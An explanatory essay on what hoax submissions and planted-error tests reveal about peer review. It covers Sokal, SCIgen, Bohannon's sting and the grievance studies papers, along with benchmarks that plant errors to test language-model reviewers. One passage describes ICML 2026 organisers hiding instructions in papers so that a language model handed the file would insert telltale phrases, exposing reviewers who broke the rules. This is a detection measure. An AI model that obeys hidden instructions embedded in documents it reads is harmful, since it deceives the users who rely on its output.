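# Missing nonsense and missing subtle errors: what hoax papers reveal about expert review

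## Two ways for expert review to fail, and how each is tested

Peer review is the critical assessment of a manuscript by experts, usually from outside the journal's staff, before an editor decides whether to publish it. Conferences use it too, and some now ask language models for reviews alongside the human ones. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which writes recommendations for medical journals, acknowledges in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* that the actual value of peer review is widely debated. People who want to test it often send reviewers a deliberately bad paper. Some bad papers are nonsense throughout, while others are competent work with a mistake in them. A journal that accepts nonsense would not necessarily miss a mistake in competent work.

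Suppose an editor receives two manuscripts. A text generator wrote one of them, which has an abstract, headings and forty references. A typical sentence in it reads: "The membrane therefore hospitalises its own logarithm, in agreement with the kidneys of Figure 2."

The other manuscript describes a clinical trial in which surgeons gave 2,000 patients a new wound dressing and another 2,000 the usual one. Nurses checked every patient and found 240 infections under the new dressing and 180 under the usual one. The manuscript reports infection rates of 12 per cent for the new dressing and 15 per cent for the usual one, and recommends the new dressing. The design is good, the prose is clear, and the 12 per cent is correct. But the 15 per cent is 180 out of 1,200, the number of patients in the usual-dressing group who came back for a later interview. Out of 2,000 the rate is 9 per cent, so the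 new dressing did worse.

To catch the gibberish, a reviewer only has to read any one paragraph and be willing to write that it is nonsense. Catching the error in the dressing trial is much harder. The reviewer has to remember from the methods section that nurses checked all 2,000 patients, find the infection counts in a table, redo a division that looks too simple to be wrong, ask where 1,200 came from, and see that the corrected result no longer supports the recommendation. A conscientious reviewer can read every word of that manuscript and miss the error. If the manuscript had given only the percentages, the reviewer could not have redone the division without the data, and as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out about epidemiology, reviewers seldom have the data or the analysis code, or the time to go through them.

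### Where a review can go wrong

The editor sees the manuscript first. ICMJE doesn't require journals to send every submission out for review, so an editor can reject the gibberish after reading half a page, though it will get through if the editor doesn't look. The dressing trial will pass any ordinary screening because its topic suits the journal and it has no obvious errors. Some journals have no review after this stage. ICMJE warns of "predatory" journals, which accept almost everything for a fee and often claim to do peer review but don't.

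Next the editor chooses reviewers, and can choose badly or not at all. The physicist Alan Sokal complained that *Social Text*, the cultural-studies journal that published his 1996 parody of writing on quantum gravity, ran the piece "without bothering to consult anyone knowledgeable in the subject", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *What Good Is an Academic Hoax in the Age of Post-Truth?* A poorly matched reviewer can let either manuscript through. An outsider can accept nonsense in heavy jargon by assuming that specialists understand it, and a fine surgeon who has no habit of checking rates can accept the dressing trial.

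The reviewer then has to read the passage and notice the error, and radiology researchers have a way of telling these two steps apart. Kundel and Nodine tracked the eyes of radiologists who were searching chest x-rays for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that in about 30 per cent of the errors the radiologist's eyes never landed on the nodule, in about 25 per cent they rested on it for less than 600 milliseconds, and in the remaining 45 per cent they stayed longer but the radiologist still did not report it. These are usually called search, recognition and decision errors, as they are in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. A reviewer of the dressing trial could likewise skip the table, read "15 per cent" without noticing a problem, or wonder about it briefly and let it go. The three categories carry over to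 manuscripts, but the percentages do not, and the 600-millisecond cutoff is the researchers' own convention. A reviewer who misses gibberish has probably made a search error, because the gibberish is on every line.

A reviewer who notices a problem still has to report it clearly enough for the editor to act on it. A request to clarify the denominators, for example, doesn't tell the editor that the conclusion is backwards. The editor, whom the ICMJE holds responsible for everything the journal publishes, makes the final decision and need not follow the reviewers' recommendations to accept or reject. Reviewers may therefore have found the fault in a bad paper that was published, or missed it in one that was rejected because the editor thought the topic unsuitable.

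Two quantities describe the middle of this sequence. *Engagement* is whether a reviewer reads and checks the paper at all. *Skill* is the chance that an engaged reviewer notices an error of a given difficulty.

### Incoherence, discrepancy and subtle error

*Incoherence* is a text's failure to make sense or to agree with itself. Examples range from the hospitalised logarithm to two conflicting numbers ten pages apart. A *discrepancy* is the narrower case of two or more statements or results in one paper that cannot all be true. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests review systems by automatically inserting such contradictions into manuscripts. One advantage is that a system cannot find the contradiction directly by searching online, because it exists only in the altered copy. A *subtle error* is a false or unsupported claim that reads as competent and is noticed only when somebody checks it.

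An error can be both a discrepancy and a subtle error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers to test AI reviewers, which are language models, with or without tools, asked to referee a paper. In one copy, a sentence declares about 40 per cent of a set of models inadmissible and the remaining 75 per cent acceptable. In another, a constant is 370 in one place and 360 in two others. Both are discrepancies, and the second is also a subtle error because only a reader who compares distant passages will find it. The error in the dressing trial is also both, but if only the percentages had been printed, it would have been a subtle error without a discrepancy.

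An error is harder to catch when the reader has to compare distant parts of a paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "surface errors" only for small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or an altered subscript, that a reader can catch within a single equation. Catching one takes close reading and perhaps some algebra, but the reader doesn't have to remember anything from another section.

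### How hard an error is to see, and how much it matters

A subtle error can be a serious one. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* gives the example of an author typing 1.70 instead of 1.07. The misprint looks the same on the page whatever the number represents, but its effects differ. If the number is a chi-square statistic, an intermediate quantity in a significance test, the misprint is a nuisance that usually has no further consequences. If it is a relative risk, a 7 per cent increase in risk has become a 70 per cent increase, and somebody may later use that figure in a policy analysis.

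One can grade importance by what happens to the conclusions. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* does this for 38 errors that journals had corrected in published trial reports. Six were major, meaning that they affected the analysis or reading of a primary outcome and so the conclusions; 20 were minor and 12 trivial. One of the major errors was a study length of 158 weeks where the true length was 216. Nothing about "158 weeks" looks wrong. A misspelt word in a title is the reverse case, plain to see and harmless. (These 38 errors are ones that somebody eventually caught, so they may be easier to see than the errors that remain in print.)

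Tests that grade errors by severity do not always separate an error's size from its visibility. Zubeldia and colleagues grade errors as subtle, clear or blatant. Under "general issues", a typo is subtle and a contradiction between the abstract and the body is blatant, so the grades reflect size at least as much as visibility. The labels can look odd in mathematics. Starting an infinite sum at zero instead of one is graded subtle, although it makes the first term a division by zero. Writing the square of the Lorentz factor, a standard quantity in relativity, as 1/√(1−v²) instead of 1/(1−v²) is graded blatant, although the category is called "wrong-but-plausible formula". Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is meant to hold within each type of error, not across types. When detection rises with severity on such a scale, part of the rise may come from bigger errors and part from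 more visible ones.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead holds the importance of errors constant by planting only errors that invalidate a key claim of the paper. Its procedure filters out trivial or superficial edits, so the remaining errors should be both fatal and hard to find. It also distinguishes errors from limitations, such as a thin literature review, which weaken a paper but don't necessarily invalidate its argument.

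### Hoaxes and planted errors as instruments

A *hoax submission*, or sting, is a deliberately worthless or flawed paper sent to a journal or conference to see whether it gets in. The hoaxer usually sends much the same paper to different venues and counts acceptances. Because the editors and reviewers don't know they are being tested, they behave as they normally do. But each submission produces only a single yes or no from the whole chain of stages, and the hoaxer often cannot tell which stage was responsible. If a venue accepts gibberish, the reviewers may have skimmed it, the editor may have ignored them, or there may have been no reviewers.

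In a *planted-error test*, the tester adds known errors to a sound paper and counts how many each reviewer reports. The share reported is the *detection rate*. Human reviewers have taken such tests, and according to *Keep calm and carry on*, those at the *BMJ* found on average about three of nine major errors. Most of the newer tests are for AI reviewers. Testers plant errors because nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary paper, and the detection rate can't be calculated without one. They can also vary the type, difficulty and importance of the errors while keeping the rest of the paper the same. Zubeldia and colleagues use four copies of each paper, one clean and three with four errors each. Nearly every combination of error type and severity occurs once across the three altered copies.

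One weak point of such a test is the choice of errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but his first set was so basic that the language models immediately scored at or near the maximum, and the test could not rank them. He then made the errors harder, in part by deleting information that a careful reader would ask for.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a detection. A reviewer of the dressing trial who writes "the infection rates need more discussion" has commented on the right part of the paper without identifying the error. *ProReviewer* (2026) requires a comment to identify the specific flaw, and uses a language model to judge whether it does. Human annotators agreed with 88 per cent of the detections that the model credited. The rest were comments on a related claim that did not name the flaw. Xi and colleagues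 instead ask a model to list the passages most likely to contain a serious error, and count a detection if one of the top-ranked passages contains one.

If a starting paper already has a serious mistake, a reviewer may report that mistake and get no credit for it. Xi and colleagues therefore use papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference, though they acknowledge that accepted papers can contain errors.

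### Why a test needs sound papers

A test of expert review needs sound papers as well as bad ones. A journal that rejects everything will reject every hoax, and a reviewer who objects to every number in the dressing trial will object to the 15 per cent, but neither has shown any judgement. For venues, the tester measures how much more often a venue rejects the bad papers than the sound ones. For individual reviews, the tester measures the detection rate together with the *false-positive rate*, the share of a reviewer's objections that turn out to be wrong.

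Litvak's best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors while making 512 comments. Litvak acknowledges that nobody checked whether the other comments were correct. He also notes that the more successful systems generally raised more issues, so some of their lead could come from volume alone. Zubeldia and colleagues use their clean copies to check whether objections are correct. The original authors may have made mistakes of their own, so a separate procedure classifies each objection to a clean copy as "confirmed", "false" or "ambiguous" rather than assuming it is false.

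Confident rejections can mislead as badly as acceptances. In 1982 Peters and Ceci reported resubmitting published psychology articles to the journals that had published them, under fictitious authors and institutions. Nine went through review unrecognised, and the journals rejected eight of them. The abstract, part of which Blattman reprints, gives the grounds in many cases as "serious methodological flaws". The original referees may have missed real flaws, or the new referees may have found fault because the names were unknown. The rejections alone do not show which, but an observer who saw only them would have credited these journals with high standards.

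Critics of hoaxes who ask for a control often mean something other than a set of sound papers. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the biologist Michael Eisen's objection that the journalist John Bohannon, in his 2013 sting of open-access journals, sent nothing to subscription journals. That omission rules out a comparison between the two kinds of publisher, whereas leaving out sound papers rules out any conclusion about whether the journals that rejected a hoax paper could tell good work from bad.

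### A two-factor model

A small model shows how the results of the two tests can come apart. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data here:

chance of reporting an error = engagement × skill at that difficulty

Researchers on educational testing use a similar model. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* describes Wise and DeMars's effort-moderated model, in which a test-taker either works on a question or guesses rapidly. The chance of a right answer rises with ability if the test-taker works on the question, but stays at chance level if they guess, which is one in four on a question with four options. A reviewer who never opened the dressing trial has practically no chance of describing its wrong denominator by luck, so the guessing term drops out and the model reduces to engagement times skill.

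Suppose there are two venues, X and Y. Reviewers at Venue X are overworked specialists who seldom read the paper but are good at finding errors when they do. Reviewers at Venue Y nearly always read it, but they rarely notice errors that aren't obvious.

| | Engagement | Skill, obvious errors | Skill, subtle errors | Reports obvious | Reports subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue X | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.285 | 0.18 |
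| Venue Y | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | about 0.90 | 0.095 |

Y is much more likely than X to report the obvious error in a nonsense hoax, at about 0.90 against 0.285, but X is nearly twice as likely as Y to report a subtle error. Adding a second, independent reviewer with the same numbers would raise all the chances without changing which of the two is more likely to report each kind of error. The chances would be 0.49 at X and 0.99 at Y for the obvious error, and 0.33 at X and 0.18 at Y for the subtle one.

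Under this model, a hoax still provides some evidence about subtle errors. Reviewers can't report an error in a paper they haven't read, so the detection rate for any kind of error can't exceed the engagement rate. X reports only 0.285 of obvious errors, and its engaged reviewers catch 0.95 of them, so its engagement rate is 0.30. Its detection rate for subtle errors can't be higher than that, however skilled its reviewers are. Y's success with nonsense puts its upper limit at 0.95, but its actual rate for subtle errors is a tenth of that. Failing a hoax is therefore evidence of poor detection of subtle errors, but reviewers can pass one and still miss most of them.

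A tester who sends both sorts of error to the same venue can cancel out engagement by dividing the detection rate for subtle errors by the rate for obvious ones. This leaves the ratio of the two skills, about 0.63 at X and 0.11 at Y. Psychophysicists, who measure how faint a signal a person can detect, face a similar problem, because a single miss does not reveal whether the person was inattentive or unable to see the signal. They therefore mix in "catch trials", which *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes as trials with the signal set very high, so that misses on them can be attributed to inattention. A nonsense hoax is much like a catch trial without the rest of the experiment. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* gives the mathematical counterpart, in which lapses of attention compress the whole curve of performance against signal strength vertically and otherwise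 leave it unchanged, just as multiplying by engagement does to skill.

That result holds only if reviewers are equally engaged with easy and hard errors, which is doubtful for manuscripts. A reviewer may read closely enough to notice gibberish but not closely enough to redo a division. A similar problem arises in testing research, where *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* warns that the effort-moderated model assumes rapid guessing happens at random, and that its estimates suffer when this is false. The two-factor model also leaves out reporting and the editor's decision, and it assumes that a reviewer is equally skilled at finding all errors of equal difficulty, though someone good at arithmetic may not be as good at spotting a misdescribed citation.

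Few authors say explicitly whether missing nonsense predicts missing subtle errors, so the three answers below are partly reconstructions. The first is that a nonsense hoax measures only whether anybody read the paper, and so reveals nothing about how well an attentive reader would do with a plausible mistake. The second is that missing nonsense does predict missing subtle errors, because the same carelessness or ignorance causes both. The third is that detection depends on the kind of error, so a reviewer's record on one kind, obvious or subtle, is a poor guide to the others.

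## The case that nonsense hoaxes measure only whether anyone read the paper

Anyone who knows a field and reads a page of gibberish in it will reject the paper at once. So if a journal accepts gibberish, no competent person can have read it, and the acceptance doesn't show what errors such a person would have caught in a better paper.

Sokal comes closest to making this argument in a later essay, *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, where he writes that "not much can be deduced" from the mere fact that *Social Text* published his parody. In his view, it proves only that the editors of one "rather marginal journal" neglected their duty by consulting no physicist, not that cultural studies is nonsense or that the field's standards are generally lax. *‘Predatory’ open access*, a study of predatory journals, finds that later hoaxes show many of these journals would take almost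 anything, but are weak evidence of the quality of the average paper in them. Neither source says that accepted nonsense is no guide to the skill of reviewers who do read, so that step in the argument is a reconstruction.

The way to check the argument is to ask, for each hoax, who read the paper and what they said about it.

### Computer-generated papers

The argument best fits SCIgen, a program that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in 2005 to produce fake computer-science papers. It uses a context-free grammar, a set of sentence templates that can nest inside one another, and fills the templates with technical terms. The resulting papers are grammatical but meaningless.

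Rick Anderson, a librarian who writes for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, describes the computer scientist Cyril Labbé's search for papers generated by SCIgen. In 2012 Labbé told the IEEE, a large publisher of engineering proceedings, about 85 fake papers, and the IEEE withdrew them. In 2013 he found a new batch from the same publisher. Over a couple of years he found more than 100 SCIgen papers in over 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013, some published by the IEEE and some by Springer. Springer apologised and promised to do better. The IEEE removed its papers from its database without telling readers what had happened to them.

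No reviewer's comments on these papers are known, and there may never have been any. Labbé calls the papers "quite easy to spot". One of them appeared in a proceedings of about 500 papers and 2,170 pages, and a commenter on Anderson's post worked out that the organisers had little more than a month to review the submissions. Another commenter, who had chaired conferences, said that one or two committee members typically review each paper, that there is time for one round at most, and that rejecting a paper often means losing an attendee. A third said that at the conferences where he had presented, he did not expect anyone to read his paper before publication. Blog comments are weak evidence, but it is very hard to believe the alternative, that computer scientists read these papers and thought they were sound.

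Most of the SCIgen papers, though, were submitted without any announcement, possibly to pad a list of publications, and not as stings. At least one named author didn't know his or her name was on a paper. We therefore have a count of acceptances but not of submissions, and can't work out how often conferences fail to read what they publish.

In 2009, Phil Davis, who studies scholarly publishing, and a colleague had run a proper sting with the same program, submitting a SCIgen paper to a Bentham journal. The journal claimed the paper had been peer reviewed and accepted it for a fee of 800 dollars. Davis withdrew it.

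### How much an acceptance reveals

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a venue accepts a nonsense paper 95 per cent of the time if no competent person reads it, and 2 per cent of the time if one does, however good or bad that reader is at finding subtle errors. The 2 per cent allows for accidents, such as an editor who ignores the report. Acceptance is then 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 times as likely for an unread paper as for a read one. An observer who initially gave the paper a 50 per cent chance of going unread should raise that to about 98 per cent after an acceptance. An observer who started at 10 per cent should raise it to 84 per cent.

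The result is different for skill. Suppose that half of the venue's reviewers are strong and catch 60 per cent of subtle errors in the papers they read, while the other half are weak and catch 10 per cent. If both groups read half of what they receive, a nonsense paper has the same chance of getting past a strong reviewer as a weak one: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.485. The acceptance therefore doesn't change the odds that the reviewer was strong rather than weak.

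The result depends on the assumptions, as the other rows of this table show.

| Assumption | Nonsense gets past a strong reviewer | Nonsense gets past a weak reviewer | Probability that the reviewer is weak, given acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who read accept 2% of nonsense; both groups read half the time | 0.485 | 0.485 | 50% |
| Strong readers accept 1%, weak readers 3%; both read half the time | 0.480 | 0.490 | 50.5% |
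| Strong readers accept 1%, weak readers 3%; the reviewer certainly read it | 0.010 | 0.030 | 75% |
| All who read accept 2%; strong reviewers read 70% of the time, weak ones 30% | 0.299 | 0.671 | 69% |

Even if weak reviewers are three times as likely as strong ones to accept nonsense they have read, an acceptance tells us little about skill when we don't know whether anyone read the paper, because nearly all acceptances come from reviewers who didn't. If we know the reviewer read it, the acceptance is decent evidence of low skill. The argument therefore applies to hoaxes that nobody read, and a single referee's report that engages with the text is enough to show that it doesn't apply.

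The last row shows where the argument is open to attack, because it assumes that reviewers who don't read the paper are no worse at finding subtle errors than those who do. If they tend to be worse, accepting a hoax is also evidence that a reviewer lacks skill. We can't tell from these numbers whether they are.

Nor does the argument make hoaxes irrelevant to subtle errors, since a venue that doesn't read its papers can't find any.

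A hoaxer has to show that a competent reader would reject the text on its merits, because insincerity alone doesn't make it nonsense. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg imagines a trade-union economist who sends a conservative magazine what he believes are false arguments against raising the minimum wage. Printing them would prove little, because the arguments might be good even though the economist doesn't believe them. The more sense a hoax text makes, the harder it is to show that a competent reader would reject it.

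### Bohannon's middle case

Bohannon's 2013 sting used a paper that did make sense. In a passage reprinted in Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), he explains that he wanted it to be "credible but mundane", with errors so grave that a competent reviewer would easily see it was unpublishable. Every version claimed that a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of a cancer cell. A computer program changed the molecule, the lichen and the cell but kept the science the same.

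His article in *Science*, *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, describes the faults. According to the caption of the first graph, the effect depends on the dose, but the data show the same modest effect at every dose. The treated cells received the molecule in a solution with a lot of alcohol, which is toxic to cells, while the control cells received no alcohol. To notice these faults, a reviewer has to compare a caption with a graph and know what a control group is for. That is harder than spotting gibberish, but much easier than spotting the wrong denominator in the dressing trial.

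If strong readers would accept such a paper 5 per cent of the time and weak readers 35 per cent, and the other assumptions in the table's first row stay the same, the paper gets past 50 per cent of strong reviewers and 65 per cent of weak ones. An acceptance then raises the probability that the reviewer is weak from 50 to 57 per cent, which is still a small increase.

Bohannon sent the paper to 304 journals. By the time *Science* went to press, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Another 29 seemed derelict, and 20 were still considering it. He reported that only 36 of the 304 submissions drew any comment on the paper's scientific faults, and editors accepted 16 of those 36 anyway.

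He counted 106 journals that had visibly done some reviewing. Big Think's *Science's Peer Review Sting* reprints a reader's tables of his data, sorted by outcome and by whether the review was substantial, superficial or absent. The remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction, using the numbers from both sources.

| What the journal sent back | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the scientific faults | 16 | 20 |
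| Only superficial comments | 62 | 8 |
| No sign of review | 79 | 70 |

Half of the acceptances showed no sign of review, as one would expect if the sting mainly measured whether anyone read the paper. Retraction Watch reports that when the fictitious author told an editor at the *Journal of Biochemical and Pharmacological Research* that the paper was fatally flawed and should be retracted, the editor replied that a correction would be enough.

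The 70 rejections in the bottom row are a reason not to equate "no review" with "unread". Hackett, Moulton and Raff (2013) report in *Passing the test* that the handling editor at *Biology Open* rejected the paper without sending it out for review, presumably after looking at it. Other editors may have rejected it merely because lichens were outside their journal's subject.

The 16 acceptances in the top row are a different kind of failure, because reviewers at these journals had read the paper and found something scientifically wrong with it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Bohannon answered such criticism with a "revised" version that added photographs of lichens, fancier formatting and more detail about methods but left every fatal flaw in place, and the editors accepted it. The reviewers had shown both engagement and skill, but the paper got through because nobody made sure that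 the revision met their objections.

*The Journal of International Medical Research*, published by Sage, appears to be an example. Its review is classed as substantial in the data. But Language Log's *The open access hoax and other failures of peer review* quotes Bohannon's account that the journal accepted the paper without asking for any change to the science and enclosed a $3,100 invoice. The editor-in-chief took full responsibility and said the journal could still have rejected the paper during technical editing.

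The middle row is the hardest to interpret. Sixty-two journals accepted the paper after sending only superficial comments, such as notes on layout. Somebody at those journals opened the file, but they may have looked only at the headings and reference style, or they may have studied the graph and seen nothing wrong with it. The argument holds only if the first explanation is true of nearly all of them, and the data don't show whether it is. If all 70 journals in that row had a reviewer who read for content, then such reviewers found a scientific fault at 36 of 106 journals, or 34 per cent. If none did, they found one at 36 out of 36. The detection rate among reviewers who read Bohannon's paper for content could therefore be anywhere from 34 to 100 per cent.

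A comparison of publishers somewhat supports the argument, though indirectly. Bohannon drew his journals from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which is meant to list reputable ones, and from the librarian Jeffrey Beall's list of publishers he suspected of being predatory. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013), Davis reports that 45 per cent of the directory's journals accepted the paper, compared with 82 per cent of those on Beall's list. Davis criticises Beall for judging publishers on appearances alone. If he did, he could not have known how well their referees found mistakes, yet the journals on his list were still more likely to accept the paper. This difference is easier to explain if the sting was detecting sham review. It isn't decisive, because a publisher that cares little about review probably doesn't recruit strong reviewers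 either.

Language Log argues that the bad papers in journals that do review submissions, such as *Science*, typically present exciting results with deep conceptual or experimental flaws, rather than meaningless text with random words filling the slots. If that is right, reading submissions keeps out nonsense but lets many flawed papers through, so the absence of nonsense from a journal is only weak evidence that its reviewers are good.

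### A test with no error in the paper

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested reviewers' engagement without using a bad paper. As Library Learning Space describes, they hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review. If a reviewer gave the file to a language model and asked for a review, the instructions prompted the model to include certain phrases, and the organisers then searched the reviews for them. The reviewers they caught had broken the conference's rules on using language models.

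Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because reviewers connected with those papers had broken the rules. The number of these reviewers is 398 in one version of the announcement and 506 in another.

This test has an advantage over a hoax, because the organisers know which review failed and who submitted it. The result also doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill, so finding the phrases in a report doesn't show whether the reviewer is good or bad at spotting subtle errors.

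Hidden prompts are a rough measure of reading, however. A reviewer who skims the abstract and writes a vague report by hand will pass, while one who reads every page and then gives the file to a model to draft the report may fail. So the 2 per cent is not the share of reviewers who didn't read their papers, or even a reliable minimum for that share. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has also used hidden prompts. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes a critic, Atito, who thinks they may filter out some problem cases but won't solve peer review's larger problems. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, calls them "viable and feasible".

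Reviewers who hand their work to language models also make nonsense hoaxes harder to interpret. If the model recognises gibberish and the reviewer passes on its verdict, the venue will reject a paper that no person has read. In the likelihood example, the chance that an unread paper is accepted would drop from 95 per cent towards 2 per cent. The rejection of a SCIgen paper would then no longer be good evidence that a human expert had looked at it.

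### Hoaxes that people did read

Some hoaxes got past people who had read them. *Social Text* did not send Sokal's parody to outside referees, but its editors did read it. In a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), the literary scholar Franco Moretti writes that the board "read and reread the article" without understanding it. He quotes the editors' explanation that they took it for a professional scientist's earnest attempt to find support in postmodern philosophy. Steve Fuller, a sociologist whose article appeared alongside Sokal's, admits in another letter that he didn't see through the hoax at first. He took Sokal for a physicist who knew too little about the history of physics. In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal notes with amusement that one of the editors still didn't believe the piece was a parody after he had publicly said it was.

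A defender of the argument can reply that none of these people was competent in the subject. Sokal partly agrees. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, he says it is understandable that the editors couldn't judge the technical parts, but more surprising that they missed the article's "overall illogic". He told Discover, in *I Refute It Thus*, that they should have noticed his absurd analogies between quantum mechanics and politics even without knowing the physics.

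The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel make the same point in Lingua Franca. One passage of the parody connects the "pro-choice" position on abortion with the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory about choosing one member from each set in a collection. The axiom has nothing to do with abortion, and Boghossian and Nagel say that catching such blunders takes no subtle understanding of mathematics, physics or philosophy. They conclude that the editors were incompetent and don't suggest that they were inattentive.

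The argument can still hold despite this if the editors of *Social Text* don't count as competent readers, but somebody has to decide who is competent before seeing the verdict. If a competent reader is defined as one who would have rejected the paper, no hoax could count against the argument. By training, the editors were unqualified to judge the physics but qualified to judge whether an essay on culture and politics was coherent. They failed at both, and inattention doesn't explain either failure.

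The "grievance studies" papers of 2017–18 are an even bigger problem for the argument. Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian (a different philosopher from Paul) wrote 20 papers and sent them to journals in gender studies and neighbouring fields. By the time the project became public in October 2018, journals had accepted seven and published four. One of the published papers, in *Gender, Place & Culture*, reported invented observations of nearly 10,000 dogs in the parks of Portland, Oregon, and drew conclusions from them about rape culture among humans. Referees read these papers, wrote reports, praised some of the work, and asked for revisions, which the hoaxers made.

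Much of this is still consistent with the argument. The hoaxers wrote in the magazine *Areo* that their first and crudest papers failed, and that they began to succeed after studying the literature and learning from the referees. The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz, who re-examined the project in 2021, likewise found that following the referees' advice taught the hoaxers fairly quickly how to write an acceptable article. Referees who reject crude absurdities and improve the rest are doing roughly what we would expect, on this argument, from people who read the papers. By the end, the hoaxers' papers were no longer nonsense in the way SCIgen's are.

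The invented data, such as those on fictitious dogs, don't reflect very badly on the referees either, because the referees were lied to. Boghossian and Nagel pointed out in 1996 that a referee generally has to take an experimental report on trust, because there is usually no way to verify it, whereas the cogency of a theoretical argument is "fully open to view". The hoaxers also quoted the referees' reports selectively. David Schieber, a graduate student in sociology who had refereed one of the papers, complained that they published his encouraging remarks although he had recommended rejection.

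But some of the faults were visible in the text. The hoaxers say they included implausible statistics and conclusions that the data would not have supported even if it had been real. Specialist referees read those papers, commented on them in detail, and recommended some for publication. A failure to read the papers can't explain those recommendations. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the papers were too coherent to count as nonsense hoaxes. But then an accepted hoax proves inattention only if the paper was absurd enough, and the hoaxer is not a neutral judge of that. The referees' reports are much better evidence of whether anyone read the paper, but for most hoaxes nobody has published any.

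## The case that missing nonsense predicts missing subtle errors

In its simplest form, the second answer is that a reviewer who lets a page of gibberish through will probably not notice that somebody has divided 180 infections by the wrong number of patients. It covers hoaxes that people read as well as those that nobody opened, because a reviewer who misses nonsense through laziness, haste or ignorance should also miss an error that is harder to spot.

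The full argument is a reconstruction, though *Problems and challenges of predatory journals* comes fairly close to it. The article says that computer-generated papers and papers about Star Wars got into predatory journals because these journals have "no quality control whatsoever". A journal with no quality control would also miss subtle errors, but the article doesn't make this point.

Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* from 1991 to 2004, is a more prominent proponent of the view that peer review fails generally. *Decisions, decisions* quotes a blog post in which he calls peer review "faith not evidence based" and compares belief in it to belief in the Loch Ness monster. In *Peer Review* (2020), a reprinted chapter of his book on medical journals, he concludes that the process has many easily identified defects and little evidence in its favour. His evidence on error detection comes from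 tests in which the *BMJ* planted errors in papers, and by his account most reviewers found about a quarter of them. This gives him good grounds for saying that reviewers miss serious errors in competent-looking papers. But it doesn't show that reviewers who would miss nonsense miss more of these errors, because the tests didn't include any nonsense.

His counts may also understate what the reviewers noticed. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, writes that she was unknowingly one of the reviewers. She named three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She would have scored at most three out of eight, although her verdict on the paper was right.

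### A ladder of errors

The simplest way to link the two failures is to suppose that errors can be ranked by how hard they are to catch, and that anyone who misses an easy one also misses the harder ones. The social scientist Louis Guttman formalized this idea in the 1940s. On a Guttman scale, anyone who succeeds at one item also succeeds at every easier item. Arithmetic is roughly like this, since nearly every child who can do long division can also add.

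Here is how six imaginary reviewers might do on four papers with one error each.

| Reviewer | Gibberish | Abstract contradicts results | Faulty control group | Wrong denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| B | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| C | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| D | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| E | caught | caught | caught | caught |
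| F | missed | missed | missed | caught |

Reviewers A to E form a perfect Guttman scale. If we know that one of them caught two errors, we know which two. A reviewer in this group who misses the gibberish will also miss every other error, including all the subtle ones.

This limit is stricter than the one in the two-factor model, where a venue's detection rate for subtle errors can't exceed its engagement rate. The ladder also applies to people who did read the paper, such as the editors of *Social Text*.

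Reviewer F doesn't fit the pattern. F could be a statistician who recomputes every rate in the tables and leaves the prose to somebody else. Researchers measure how well data fit a Guttman scale with the coefficient of reproducibility, which is 1 minus the share of entries that break the pattern. Changing one of the table's 24 entries would bring F into line, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/24, or about 0.96, which looks excellent. But only A and F missed the gibberish, and F caught the wrong denominator. Errors can therefore fit the scale very well overall even when missing the gibberish is a poor guide to whether a reviewer will miss the hardest error.

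Real reviewers are less consistent than A to E, so a realistic ladder has to use probabilities. On that ladder, a reviewer's chance of catching an error rises with skill and falls with the error's difficulty. Missing the gibberish lowers our estimate of the reviewer's chance of catching harder errors, but not to zero.

### Why failing is more informative than passing

Even on a perfect ladder, catching the gibberish is only weak evidence that a reviewer will catch the harder errors. Reviewers B, C, D and E all catch the gibberish, but only E catches the wrong denominator.

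Suppose 90 out of 100 reviewers catch a piece of nonsense and 18 catch a subtle error. On a strict ladder, all 18 are among the 90. A reviewer who misses the nonsense therefore has no chance of catching the subtle error, while one who catches the nonsense has a chance of 18/90, or 20 per cent, only slightly above the 18 per cent for all reviewers. In general, catching the nonsense multiplies the chance by 1 divided by the share of reviewers who catch it, so the easier the nonsense is to catch, the less the chance rises.

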